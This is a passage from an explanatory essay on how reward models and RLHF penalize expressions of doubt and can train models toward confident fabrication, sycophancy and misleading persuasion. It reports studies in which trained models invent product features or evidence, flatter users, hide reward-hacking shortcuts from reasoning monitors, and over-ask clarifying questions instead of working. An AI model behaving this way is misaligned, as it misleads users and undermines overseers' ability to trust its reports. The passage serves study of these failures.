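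One of the five, the OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues had tested, had the smallest penalty. That may be because its accuracy was already too low to fall much. On one set of mathematics solutions, it picked the right one only half the time even when the solutions contained no hedge.

To remove the penalty, Fein and colleagues changed what happens inside the reward model. A reward model turns a text into a long list of numbers and then computes a score from the list. Fein and colleagues averaged the lists for several hundred hedged answers, did the same for the direct versions, and subtracted one average from the other. They scaled the result to length 1, which gives a direction, *p*, that roughly stands for hedging. Then, for any new text with the list *h*, they computed

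*h* − (*p* · *h*) *p*,

where *p* · *h* measures how far the list points in the hedging direction. The reward model computes its score from what remains.

Suppose each list has only two numbers and *p* is (0.6, 0.8). A direct answer has the list (5, 10), and its hedged version has (6.8, 12.4). For the direct answer, *p* · *h* is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 11, and subtracting 11 times *p* leaves (−1.6, 1.2). For the hedged version, *p* · *h* is 14, and subtracting 14 times *p* leaves the same list, so the two answers now get the same score. Real hedges also change a text's list in other ways, so the two scores won't match exactly.

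| Reward model | Accuracy lost when the right answer is hedged (points) | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant (2023) | 9.4 | −3.6 |
| Allen Institute, 8B | 22.6 | 0.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen, 8B | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| Skywork-Llama, 8B (top-ranked) | 27.1 | 0.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen, 0.6B | 30.6 | −1.5 |

The negative figures mean that hedging now slightly helped the right answer. The models' average score on a broad test of reward models stayed at about 70%, so the correction did little damage elsewhere. It also requires no retraining.

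The correction doesn't make reward models consistently score honest doubt higher, however. Corrected models scored the hedged version of a wrong answer above the direct version between 44% and 83% of the time, depending on the model and the test. Under the ideal order, the direct version would never score higher.

The same technique can also weaken a useful link between confidence and accuracy. In a second experiment, Fein and colleagues labeled answers "low," "medium" or "high" confidence and checked whether the label a reward model scored highest matched its accuracy. Deleting the confidence directions roughly doubled the correlation for one model, from 0.18 to 0.39. For the top-ranked model it cut the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, presumably because that model's preference for confident labels already depended partly on whether the answer was right. Deleting half as much left that model's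 correlation unchanged.

Fein and colleagues didn't train a language model with the corrected reward models, so they can't say how much more often a chatbot trained with them would admit doubt. They also tested only one form of hedge, on questions with checkable answers.

### When a hedge deserves a lower score

Some penalty for hedging is justified. Fein and colleagues propose an order in which a direct right answer beats a hedged right one, and the game with Marvin shows why. A reader who relies on a direct answer gains a point if it is right and loses one if it is wrong. If Marvin hedges, the reader looks the answer up and neither gains nor loses a point, whether Marvin was right or wrong. These scores fit the proposed order.

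In this game, the direct version is worth more on average only if its chance of being right is above one half. OpenAI's confidence thresholds work the same way. A rater who knows that an answer is right is therefore justified in marking down a hedged version of it. The models of Ouyang and colleagues, which wouldn't give a definite answer about a cannonball and a pumpkin, needed some of their hedging penalized.

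The penalty for expressing doubt does harm when nobody knows whether the answer is right. It should then depend on how likely the answer is to be right, but in some of the reward models it hardly did. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, the top-ranked model preferred the direct version of a right answer 99.7% of the time when it could pick out the right answer, and 98.6% of the time when it couldn't. After the correction, these figures fell to 65.4% and 33.7%. This was an improvement because the preference now varied with whether the model could pick out the right answer, but the model also lost much of its justified preference for direct answers when it could.

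The form of the hedge may also matter. In Gaertig and Simmons's studies, people mark down expressions of self-doubt, such as "I'm not entirely sure," but accept ranges and probabilities. None of the tests above compared a reward model's scores for "82%" and "between 70% and 90%, going by Spain." If reward models score ranges as people do, the penalty for this most useful kind of doubt could be much smaller than 22.6 points.

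### Vagueness as a way around the penalty

A model under pressure to avoid hedges can also become vague and write something like "Portuguese renewals held up well."

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested how reward models score vague writing. For 100 questions, mostly about research on language technology, the researchers used a language model to rewrite answers so that a few specific claims became many general ones. Three people judged each pair of answers. Four reward models disagreed with the majority on more than half the pairs, and they chose the vague version much more often than people did.

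Bharadwaj and colleagues also studied length, lists, jargon and flattery in the same way. Averaged over all five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and winning was −0.12 for human judges and +0.36 for a reward model, so the reward model tended to favor features that people mildly disliked.

They traced some of this to the training data. In a sample of that data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, raters chose it 54.4% of the time. That preference was slight, yet the reward models trained on this data disagreed with people about jargon more than half the time. Hedges similarly showed a small gap in the labels but a big gap in the scores. One possible reason is that a reward model can detect jargon and hedges more easily than errors, so it relies on them instead.

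To correct the reward models, they took training pairs in which neither answer was vague, rewrote the rejected answer to make it vague, and added the new pair to the data with the original chosen answer as the winner. After further training, the models' disagreement with people over vagueness fell by 22.8 percentage points and over jargon by 17.1. Disagreement over flattery rose slightly, from 40.6% to 44.4%, because the models already chose flattery less often than people did and now chose it even less.

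A developer could use the same method against confident fabrication by rewriting rejected answers to sound sure. But someone would first have to identify which answers are wrong or unfounded, because added confidence makes only those answers worse. Replacing a specific answer with a vague one, by contrast, makes it worse in nearly every case.

### How far the evidence supports the strong claims

*The Polite Liar* criticizes this kind of training much more strongly. It claims that raters penalize admissions of uncertainty and consistently prefer assertive answers to hedged ones. It also claims that "truth carries no gradient" in the resulting rewards, meaning that nothing in them trains a model to say what is true. The paper is philosophical and acknowledges that it offers no new measurements.

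Human raters don't consistently prefer confident answers to hedged ones. In the collections that Zhou and colleagues examined, hedged texts lost to plain ones by a few percentage points, and phrases of certainty did no better than plain statements. Reward models showed a more consistent preference. Four of the five that Fein and colleagues tested scored direct answers higher nearly every time on some tests.

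Truth does affect the reward when raters and developers can tell right answers from wrong ones. Skywork-Qwen-8B, one of the same reward models, scored a correct mathematics solution above an incorrect one 84.9% of the time, so its rewards would push a model toward correct mathematics. But raters and developers can't check a figure that nobody has collected, and in that case the claim that truth doesn't affect the reward is nearly right.

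*The Polite Liar* also argues persuasively that measurements of calibration can miss a gap between a model's internal confidence and the confidence it expresses. Suppose a model has an internal confidence of 70% in each of 50 answers and gets 35 of them right. It is perfectly calibrated, but if it writes each answer as "The answer is X," readers can't tell that they should expect 15 errors. Zhou and colleagues' participants relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, so they would have been misled by answers like these.

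As a remedy, the paper proposes dividing the strength of an answer's assertion by the strength of the evidence for it, and aiming for a ratio of about 1. It acknowledges that nobody can yet compute this ratio reliably. Strength of assertion is fairly easy to measure, because software can count hedges. The strength of the evidence behind "82%" is much harder to measure, and anyone who could measure it could check the answer directly.

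### AI judges

Language models now do some of the rating that people used to do, both in tests and in producing preference data. Early evidence suggested that they too penalized expressions of doubt. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) reports that all the AI judges it covers, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, marked down answers containing phrases about confidence, especially phrases expressing uncertainty.

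Newer judges do much better on facts. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) rewrote 500 pairs of answers so that the wrong one sounded certain ("It is definitively established that...") and the right one sounded doubtful ("It is possible that..."). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 still picked the right answer 99.0% of the time. Two smaller models, Google's Gemma 4 26B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, did so 92.8% and 92.4% of the time. Warning the two smaller models about confident phrasing raised their scores to about 96%, as did asking them to review their first decisions for bias.

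These judges can reason before they decide, whereas an ordinary reward model only produces a score. That may explain why they did much better than the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested, though the two studies also used different questions and hedges. The pairs came from TruthfulQA, a public test from 2022, so the judges may already have learned many of the answers. Yin and colleagues also don't report how the judges did on the unaltered pairs, so some of the remaining errors may have nothing to do with tone.

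Invented evidence misled the same judges far more than a confident tone did. When Yin and colleagues added made-up citations and institutions to the wrong answers and left the right ones plain, Claude Opus 4.6 picked the right answer 78.8% of the time, gpt-oss-120b 71.2% and Gemma 4 51.0%. With a warning, these figures rose to 90.6%, 82.8% and 74.8%. An assistant that fabricated "82%, according to the fourth-quarter customer report" might therefore mislead a judge that had learned to ignore confident words like "definitely."

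How much a judge should value caution is partly a matter of taste, and judges' tastes differ. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 AI judges compare about 50,000 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 separate qualities. When two judges disagreed about which answer was better, they still agreed about the answers' individual qualities in 85.9% of the comparisons that Cao and colleagues analyzed, but they weighted those qualities differently. Cao and colleagues could move a judge toward a chosen standard by computing new weights from a few hundred labeled examples, without retraining the judge. A company could presumably use this method to make its judge respect honest doubt. But new weights can't correct a judge's mistakes about facts, and judges who picked different winners agreed about factual accuracy only 64.2% of the time.

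Written instructions can also set the standard. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which describes a method for producing preference data, includes a prompt for rating whether an answer's confidence matches its correctness. The prompt treats an unhedged answer as confident, as Zhou and colleagues' participants did. It also puts answers that are right and confident in the same category as answers that contain mistakes but identify precisely where they might be wrong. That is close to the treatment an honest analyst would want. But applying the prompt requires knowing whether the answer is correct, and a judge without access to the company's records can't verify the Portuguese renewal rate.

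## What models learn when they are optimized for approval

Raters who can't verify a figure have to judge it mostly by its wording, so they may slightly prefer the answer that sounds more confident. Training a model on their ratings can turn that slight preference into a strong habit of sounding confident.

### From 55% to 88%

Suppose raters see a confident wrong answer next to a hedged right one, and choose the confident one 55% of the time. A reward model that fits these choices scores the confident answer higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20 points. The developers then train the language model to earn as much reward as possible, minus a penalty for drifting from its starting behavior. If there are only two possible answers, they are looking for the *q* that maximizes

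*q* × gap − β × (*q* ln(*q*/*q*₀) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *q*₀))).

Here *q* is the share of the time the trained model gives the confident answer, *q*₀ is that share before training, the gap is 0.20, and β is the strength of the penalty. The part that β multiplies measures drift. It is zero if *q* equals *q*₀ and grows as they move apart. At the best *q*, a small further increase would add as much penalty as reward, which gives

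new odds = old odds × exp(gap/β).

When β is 0.1, the odds of the confident answer rise about 7.4-fold. A model that gave the two answers equally often before training therefore gives the confident one about 88% of the time afterward.

The gap is the logarithm of the raters' odds, so dividing it by 0.1 amounts to raising those odds to the tenth power, which is why a few percentage points matter so much. The table shows how often the trained model gives the confident answer, with β still at 0.1.

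| Raters choosing the confident answer | Model started at 5% | Model started at 20% | Model started at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 10% | 36% | 69% |
| 55% | 28% | 65% | 88% |
| 60% | 75% | 94% | 98% |

The same arithmetic can also favor honesty. If 55% of raters chose the hedged right answer, training would cut the confident wrong one from 50% to 12%. So the result depends heavily on which answer most raters choose, and checking more answers could shift the majority to the right one.

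The example is simplified. A real model chooses among countless possible answers, and developers may stop training long before it reaches this optimum. Reward models don't copy raters' preferences exactly, and they tend to exaggerate raters' dislike of hedges. An answer's score also depends on everything else in it, so a stronger preference for something else may outweigh the preference for confidence.

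Is 55% a realistic figure? Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, estimated how much single features of an answer sway raters. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from preference data published by the AI company Anthropic and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or less assertive. Then they fitted the formula

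P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃),

where σ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry formula. Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal, and each α is the weight raters give that feature. The formula predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs that the researchers had held back.

No single feature moved the probability by more than about 6 percentage points, for example from 50% to 56%, so a 55% preference is about as much as one feature could produce in this data. Agreeing with the user was among the strongest features, but raters also favored truthful answers. Because the weights add up, a preference for truth can cancel an equal preference for confidence, as long as raters can tell which answer is true.

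### Agreeing with a user who is wrong

Sharma and colleagues mainly studied sycophancy, which means seeking a user's approval in unwanted ways. If the manager says he thinks the Portuguese renewal rate was about 82%, a sycophantic assistant agrees with him.

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested five assistants that are now long out of date, including GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. In one test, the assistant answered a question and the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. In another, the user suggested a wrong answer but said they were really not sure, which cut accuracy by up to 27%.

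Sharma and colleagues then looked at whether training for approval had caused this sycophancy, and found mixed evidence. While Anthropic was training Claude 2 by reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to praise work that the user liked and to repeat the user's mistakes. But when the researchers used the reward model from that training to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model, the chosen answers repeated users' mistakes less often. Claude 2 was also already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began. These results show that the reward model didn't discourage sycophancy strongly enough to remove it, but they don't show that training for approval created it.

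The researchers tested the reward model on 266 common misconceptions, comparing its scores for a correction and for a well-written answer that agreed with the user. The agreeing answer scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still won 45% of the time.

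Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, traced the behavior through 13 versions of openly available models, saved at different stages of training. Models fresh from pretraining rarely dropped an answer because the user objected, but every version with later training did. When the objection named another answer, most of these later versions gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. Later training includes imitating example answers as well as learning from preferences, so this result doesn't show that raters caused the behavior.

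Sycophancy is different from confident fabrication, and in these tests it often had the opposite effect, leading the assistant to abandon a confident answer that was right. The studies support only the more general claim that models trained for approval can prioritize a user's reaction over the truth.

### More approval without more right answers

A model could win approval by giving better answers or by arguing more persuasively. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the two by using tasks with known answers and comparing how often people approved of a model's work with how often it was right.

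In the first task, a small model from Meta read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it once with a reward model that imitated people's judgments of such arguments, and once with a reward model trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare answers to their own questions. In the second task, a different small model wrote computer programs. The researchers rewarded it when a program passed its two simplest tests, because people who check code tend to write only a few simple tests.

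The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the reading answers and 10 students with programming experience to judge the programs. The readers had three minutes per question, and the students had ten. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers that people approved, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
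| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three. Wen and colleagues also trained models with correctness as the reward. Those models did get more answers right, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. So the damage came from the gap between what earned the reward and what was true, not from reinforcement learning in general.

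The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't simply getting lazy. The trained model's faulty programs often passed all the tests the students wrote, and they were harder to read, so the students had to rely on those tests more.

The reading task shows how a time limit lowers the verification rate. A typical passage had about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,800 words. Most people would need about 15 minutes to read that, but the judges had three, so they couldn't check much of the evidence even though it was in front of them.

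Wen and colleagues found that the model fabricated evidence for its answers both before and after training. Its fabrications were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant before training and smoother afterward. The trained model supported one wrong answer about open-access journals with what the researchers describe as fabricated statistics, formatted like quotations, and a judge cited those statistics as a reason to agree. The researchers measured a change in how persuasive the model was, but not whether it fabricated evidence more often.

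### Claiming features that nobody has listed

The clearest evidence that training can increase fabrication comes from the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues. An assistant helps a customer who wants a certain feature, such as an 8K screen. The researchers made three versions of each of 1,200 scenarios. They told the assistant that the cheapest of three products had the feature, told it that the product lacked the feature, or left the feature out. Customers are happiest if the cheapest product has what they want, so an honest assistant often has to disappoint them.

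The third version resembles the Portuguese case. A language model sorted the assistant's claims into three categories. These are the results for Llama-3-8B, a small model, before and after RLHF aimed at customers' immediate satisfaction.

| What the assistant's information showed | Claimed the product had the feature | Said it was uncertain | Said the product lacked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature present, before | 87.5% | 8.8% | 3.7% |
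| Feature present, after | 97.8% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Nothing, before | 20.9% | 62.3% | 16.8% |
| Nothing, after | 84.5% | 9.7% | 5.8% |
| Feature absent, before | 11.8% | 26.3% | 61.9% |
| Feature absent, after | 67.9% | 6.3% | 25.8% |

Before training, the model usually admitted uncertainty when it had no information about the feature. After training, it did so less than one time in ten. The odds that it would falsely claim the feature was present rose about 21-fold when it had no information and about 16-fold when its information showed the feature was absent.

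A slight preference for invented features among raters could produce a 21-fold rise. By the amplification formula, with the penalty β at 0.1, raters would need to choose the invention only 57.5% of the time. Liang and colleagues' training may have used a different penalty, so this calculation is only an illustration.

The model seemed to retain its information about what was true. Its internal estimates of the truth changed much less than its claims did, and the Bullshit Index, which measures how little claims depend on those estimates, rose by 0.285. If the model had become sincerely overconfident, its estimates would have risen along with its claims. Instead, it behaved more like Frankfurt's bullshitter. More than 80% of its answers received the highest satisfaction rating.

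It is less clear how far this behavior spreads. Unverified claims rose by 55.6% in the shopping scenarios, but by 9.4% in a separate set of 2,400 scenarios with 100 kinds of assistants and by 4.2% on political questions. Here too, a language model did the counting. It matched the majority of human judges 70–90% of the time, but the judges often disagreed with one another about what counted as bullshit.

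The timing of the ratings also mattered. Liang and colleagues took their trained models from an earlier study, *RLHS* (2025), in which training on immediate ratings made customers more satisfied but left them with purchases that served them worse. When the researchers instead based ratings on a simulation of what happened after the purchase, the resulting models admitted when a product didn't meet the customer's needs. In the payoff formula, hindsight raises *v* because the rater finds out what the product can do before rewarding the answer.

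### The GPT-4o update

These experiments all used small or old models and incentives that researchers designed. In April 2025, OpenAI had a related problem with a product that 500 million people used every week.

On April 25 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. Users soon complained that the assistant had become obsequious, and OpenAI withdrew the update. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company as saying that the changes weakened its primary reward signal and that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback."

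A modest change in the weight given to each reward can have this effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary reward lowers a flattering answer's score by 0.2 points and the thumbs data raise it by 0.4. Flattery then loses 0.14 points overall if the primary reward counts for 90% of the total, but gains 0.04 if it counts for 60%. With β at 0.1, the first weighting would cut the odds of flattery to about a quarter of their original level and the second would raise them by about half, with no change in either reward or in how much raters like flattery.

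OpenAI's tests before the launch shared a weakness with the training. The company tried the update on a small group of users and looked at their thumbs ratings, their preferences between answers and how they used the product. If users enjoy flattery, it will improve those results just as it improved the reward. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some of OpenAI's testers felt the model was slightly "off," but the favorable user results persuaded the company to launch it.

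The problem OpenAI reported in this case was tone. It described the answers as overly supportive and disingenuous, but did not report that the model invented facts more often. Its account also doesn't show how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data contributed, because the company changed several things at once. Still, the case shows that the risk extends beyond laboratory models, and that a company with plenty of data on user approval can miss it.

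### Penalizing the admission instead of the shortcut

Reward can also change what a model discloses without improving what it does. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of the company's models, gives an example from a small training run that wasn't part of any released model. The run penalized shortcuts, meaning ways of scoring well without properly doing the task. By mistake, the penalty also applied to the reasoning the model wrote before its answer, so the model could lose points for openly discussing a shortcut.

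According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% rarer in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from 11 to 46. In a similar run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty is the likely cause of the drop in mentions.

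Raters who mark down "I'm not sure" might get a model that still guesses but no longer says so. Similarly, if the analyst's manager criticized her every time she wrote "this is an estimate," she could keep estimating but stop labeling her estimates. These are analogies, since the run didn't involve human raters or invented facts.

### How often current models guess

Leading models now differ enormously in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions on many subjects. What it calls the hallucination rate is roughly

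wrong answers / (wrong answers + questions the model declined to answer).

The rate excludes right answers, so it shows what a model does when it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. In October 2026, the firm had reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. These models ran at different effort settings, which may explain some of the variation but probably not the 55-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon.

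A model can have a high rate even when most of its answers are right. If one model gets 90 of 100 questions right, gets 6 wrong and declines 4, its rate is 60%. If another gets 30 right, gets 7 wrong and declines 63, its rate is 10%. The first model guesses far more readily when it doesn't know, yet it makes fewer errors and its answers are more likely to be correct. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0% but be useless. Artificial Analysis ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second among all models for the share of these questions it answers correctly, so it is probably more like the first model than the second.

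For a question like the manager's, however, the rate matters more than overall accuracy. Nobody has collected the Portuguese figure, so even an assistant that knows more facts can only guess or admit that it doesn't know. All of AA-Omniscience's questions have known answers, so a model's rate on them is at best a rough guide to how it would answer the manager.

The spread is strong evidence that modern training doesn't inevitably produce a model that guesses. Gemini 4 Argon declined about 24 questions for every one it answered incorrectly. Large developers generally use human ratings somewhere in training, so if Google did too, those ratings didn't prevent it from building a model that rarely guesses. OpenAI's two models have fairly similar rates, and so do Google's, which suggests that the developer's choices matter. The rates can't show which choices matter, because they don't include information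 about how the models were trained.

### Causes other than human feedback

It would be easy to read the 59% as the result of raters who reward bluffing, but several other things could produce it.

Models sometimes fabricate before any human has rated their answers. Before RLHF, Liang and colleagues' model claimed unlisted features 20.9% of the time, and Wen and colleagues' model fabricated evidence. A model that has learned to imitate text will complete a sentence about a renewal rate with a plausible number, because such sentences usually end that way. Human feedback may then encourage this behavior or fail to remove it.

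Training on problems that a program can check could also teach models to fabricate answers. If the program marks answers only as right or wrong, guessing scores better on average than admitting ignorance, as it does on the tests that developers compete over. This can happen even if no person prefers confident answers. A model that learns to always answer math questions might carry the habit over to questions about people or companies, though the size of this effect is unknown.

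AI graders could contribute too. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*). His impression comes from using the model and reading other people's reports, so it can't establish what caused the guessing. AI grading is a plausible cause, since made-up citations fooled even strong AI judges in Yin and colleagues' tests. A model trained against such judges could learn to invent sources without any human rater's approval.

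To separate these causes, researchers would need to train copies of one model that differ only in the feedback they receive, then ask them all questions that have no available answer. Liang and colleagues' study comes closest, but it compares training with no training, not one group of raters with another. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method for calculating which pressures during reinforcement learning make a trait more common. If developers applied it to confident fabrication, they might be able to estimate how much of the increase came from human ratings, and how much from AI graders or from programs that give no credit for "I don't know."

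## How feedback from workplaces differs from other training feedback

Feedback can spread a workplace's habits to an AI only if it reaches the developer and the developer can train on it. When the manager pastes "82% renewed" into his slides, he is approving the answer, but no developer learns this. Even if he clicks a thumbs-up, the developer may have promised his employer not to train on that feedback.

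Workplace judgments can enter AI training in four ways. Developers hire professionals to write and rank answers. Employees rate or edit answers inside business software. Some companies train a model further on their own data. Some coding tools learn from which suggestions programmers accept.

### Professionals who compare finished work

Hiring professionals is the surest of these routes, because a developer that pays for judgments can arrange to use them. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI researchers, shows how careful such judging can be. Experienced professionals wrote its 1,320 tasks based on their own jobs, in fields such as law, nursing and commercial property. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared models' work with a person's. The work was unlabelled, though the experts may sometimes have recognized a model's style. Each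 comparison took over an hour on average, while the readers in Wen and colleagues' experiment had three minutes. The experts also explained their choices in detail.

Even with an hour, experts often disagreed. Two experts who graded the same work agreed 71% of the time, by a measure that gives half credit if only one of them called a tie. If they had graded by coin toss, they would have agreed 50% of the time.

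GDPval is a test, and Patwardhan and colleagues don't report training OpenAI's models on the experts' choices. But they did build an automated grader to imitate the experts, and it agreed with them 66% of the time. A developer could use a similar grader to reward a model during training. The experts' preferences would then shape the model even if the experts never rated another answer.

Those tastes may not be typical. To write tasks, experts needed a record of "professional recognition, promotion, and management responsibilities." If overconfidence modestly helps people get promoted, as the studies of careers suggest, this requirement would select for somewhat overconfident people as well as able ones. But people who overrate themselves don't necessarily like figures that others invent. The graders may not have had to meet the same requirement, since Patwardhan and colleagues describe them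 only as additional experts.

A bigger limitation of GDPval, for the Portuguese question, is that reviewers checked that another professional could complete each task with the material provided. That rule is sensible for a test of skill, but it excludes cases where the right response is "we don't have that figure." Models did sometimes invent data, and graders could penalize them for it, but graders would rarely have had to choose between an invented number and an admission that no number existed. A model trained on preference data collected under the same rule could learn a lot about making a good spreadsheet but very little about leaving a cell empty when the figure is missing.

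The experts also cared about how the work looked. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best overall and was particularly strong on layout and formatting, while OpenAI's GPT-5 was particularly strong on accuracy and lost mostly because of formatting errors. This suggests that an hour of expert review covers many things besides whether the numbers are true. It doesn't show that the experts preferred good looks to accuracy, since text running off the edge of a slide is a real flaw.

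### What business terms keep out

Far more people use AI at work than rate it for a living, so their reactions would be a much larger source of workplace feedback if developers could train on them, but by default developers mostly can't.

According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company doesn't train by default on data from ChatGPT Business, ChatGPT Enterprise or its API, which other companies use to build its models into their own software. Anthropic has the same default for its commercial products. Google doesn't use prompts or documents from Workspace, its office software, to train generative models outside the customer's own domain without permission. Microsoft doesn't use prompts or replies from Copilot Chat at work or school to train foundation models, the large general models behind its assistants.

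These defaults prevent the most obvious version of the problem, in which an office assistant gradually absorbs the habits of the offices that use it. If the manager uses an assistant through his company's business plan and is delighted with "82%," his reaction normally has no effect on the developer's general model. The exceptions matter because some of them apply exactly when someone judges an answer.

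| Company | Default for business customers | What can still reach training |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No training on business or API data | Data that API customers choose to share |
| Anthropic | No training on commercial data | Chats that a user rates, and data from customers who opt in |
| Google | No training of general models on Workspace data | Data that customers give permission to use |
| Microsoft, including GitHub | No training of foundation models on work chats, and none on business coding data | Coding data from individual plans, unless the user opts out |

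Anthropic's exception is the easiest to trigger. *Is my data used for model training?* says that when an employee gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, Anthropic can store the entire conversation for up to five years and may train on it. The owner of a business plan can turn the buttons off. A customer can also opt in to sharing everything through the Development Partner Program, under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*.

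Two of Anthropic's privacy protections limit what it can learn from a rating. The stored conversation leaves out raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, unless someone copied it into the chat. Suppose the manager connects a folder of sales reports, gets "82%" and clicks thumbs-up. Anthropic receives the question, the figure and the approval without the reports, so a later reviewer can't check whether the figure was in them. Anthropic also removes the customer's identity from the feedback before using it, which makes it hard to tell whether ratings from one company favor bluffing more than ratings from another.

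OpenAI offers API customers free usage or discounts for sharing data (*Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*). If a customer turns on feedback sharing in the Playground, a page for trying out models, its employees see a thumbs-down button, so this channel collects only complaints. An employee who needs a renewal rate may well complain about the answer "I don't have that figure," but he can't complain that a figure was invented if he doesn't realize it was. If people behave this way, feedback consisting only of complaints would count against honest answers.

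Workplace feedback can also reach training through personal accounts. OpenAI may train on an individual's ChatGPT conversations unless that person opts out, and even after an opt-out, clicking a thumbs rating can send the whole conversation to training. If an employee asks work questions on her own account, her ratings can therefore reach training regardless of her employer's contract. Such ratings can matter, since OpenAI used thumbs ratings as part of the reward in training the GPT-4o update that it later withdrew. But people also use personal accounts for recipes and homework, so a developer would have trouble telling which ratings came from someone's job.

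### Training a model on the company's own records

A company can also fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on the company's own examples. This is the most direct way for a workplace's habits to influence a model. Suppose a company fine-tunes an assistant on ten years of internal memos in which analysts always gave the board a number, even when they had to invent one. By imitating the memos, the assistant would learn to answer the board's questions with numbers, even if no rater ever preferred an invented one.

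A company that rewards bluffing can teach its own assistant to bluff, but the habit would mostly stay inside that company. OpenAI promises that a customer's custom models are for that customer alone, and Anthropic permits fine-tuning solely for the customer's own use. A small amount could still spread through OpenAI customers who choose to share their fine-tuning data, which gets them a discount on some of the resulting models. A company whose analysts carefully recorded what they didn't know could teach its assistant to do the same.

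### Programmers who press Tab

Some coding tools now learn from users within hours. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with AI built in, has a feature called Tab that predicts a programmer's next change and shows it as a suggestion. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept it or keeps typing to reject it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how they turned these reactions into rewards, using a simplified example in which an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If *p* is the chance that the programmer accepts, showing a suggestion earns on average

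0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25,

so the model does best to stay silent whenever *p* is below 25%. Terven and colleagues used the same kind of rule to train models to abstain, with a stricter threshold. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated, but its new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted those it made 28% more often. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before while having to read a fifth fewer.

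Workplace feedback therefore doesn't have to encourage guessing. It taught this model to make suggestions less often, because Cursor penalized rejected suggestions but not silence. However, *p* is the chance that a programmer accepts a suggestion, and programmers may accept code that turns out to be wrong. If they accept a plausible but faulty suggestion 60% of the time, the average reward for showing it is 0.35. If they accept a correct but odd-looking one only 20% of the time, the average reward is −0.05.

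Cursor later applied a similar method to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes releasing a new version as often as every five hours, each trained on users' responses to the previous one. The new version's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often than the existing version's, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. An edit staying in the code is a better signal than a user accepting it, because a programmer who later finds a mistake will probably remove it.

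The same training taught Composer to hold back too much. Composer lost reward for bad edits but not for code it didn't write, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits. Asking is often the right thing to do, and Jackson and colleagues wanted some of it. But their reward never made it worthwhile to stop asking, and Composer's editing rate fell steeply until they changed the reward. This is the opposite of the analyst's problem, but it came from the same sort of mistake in setting the payoffs.

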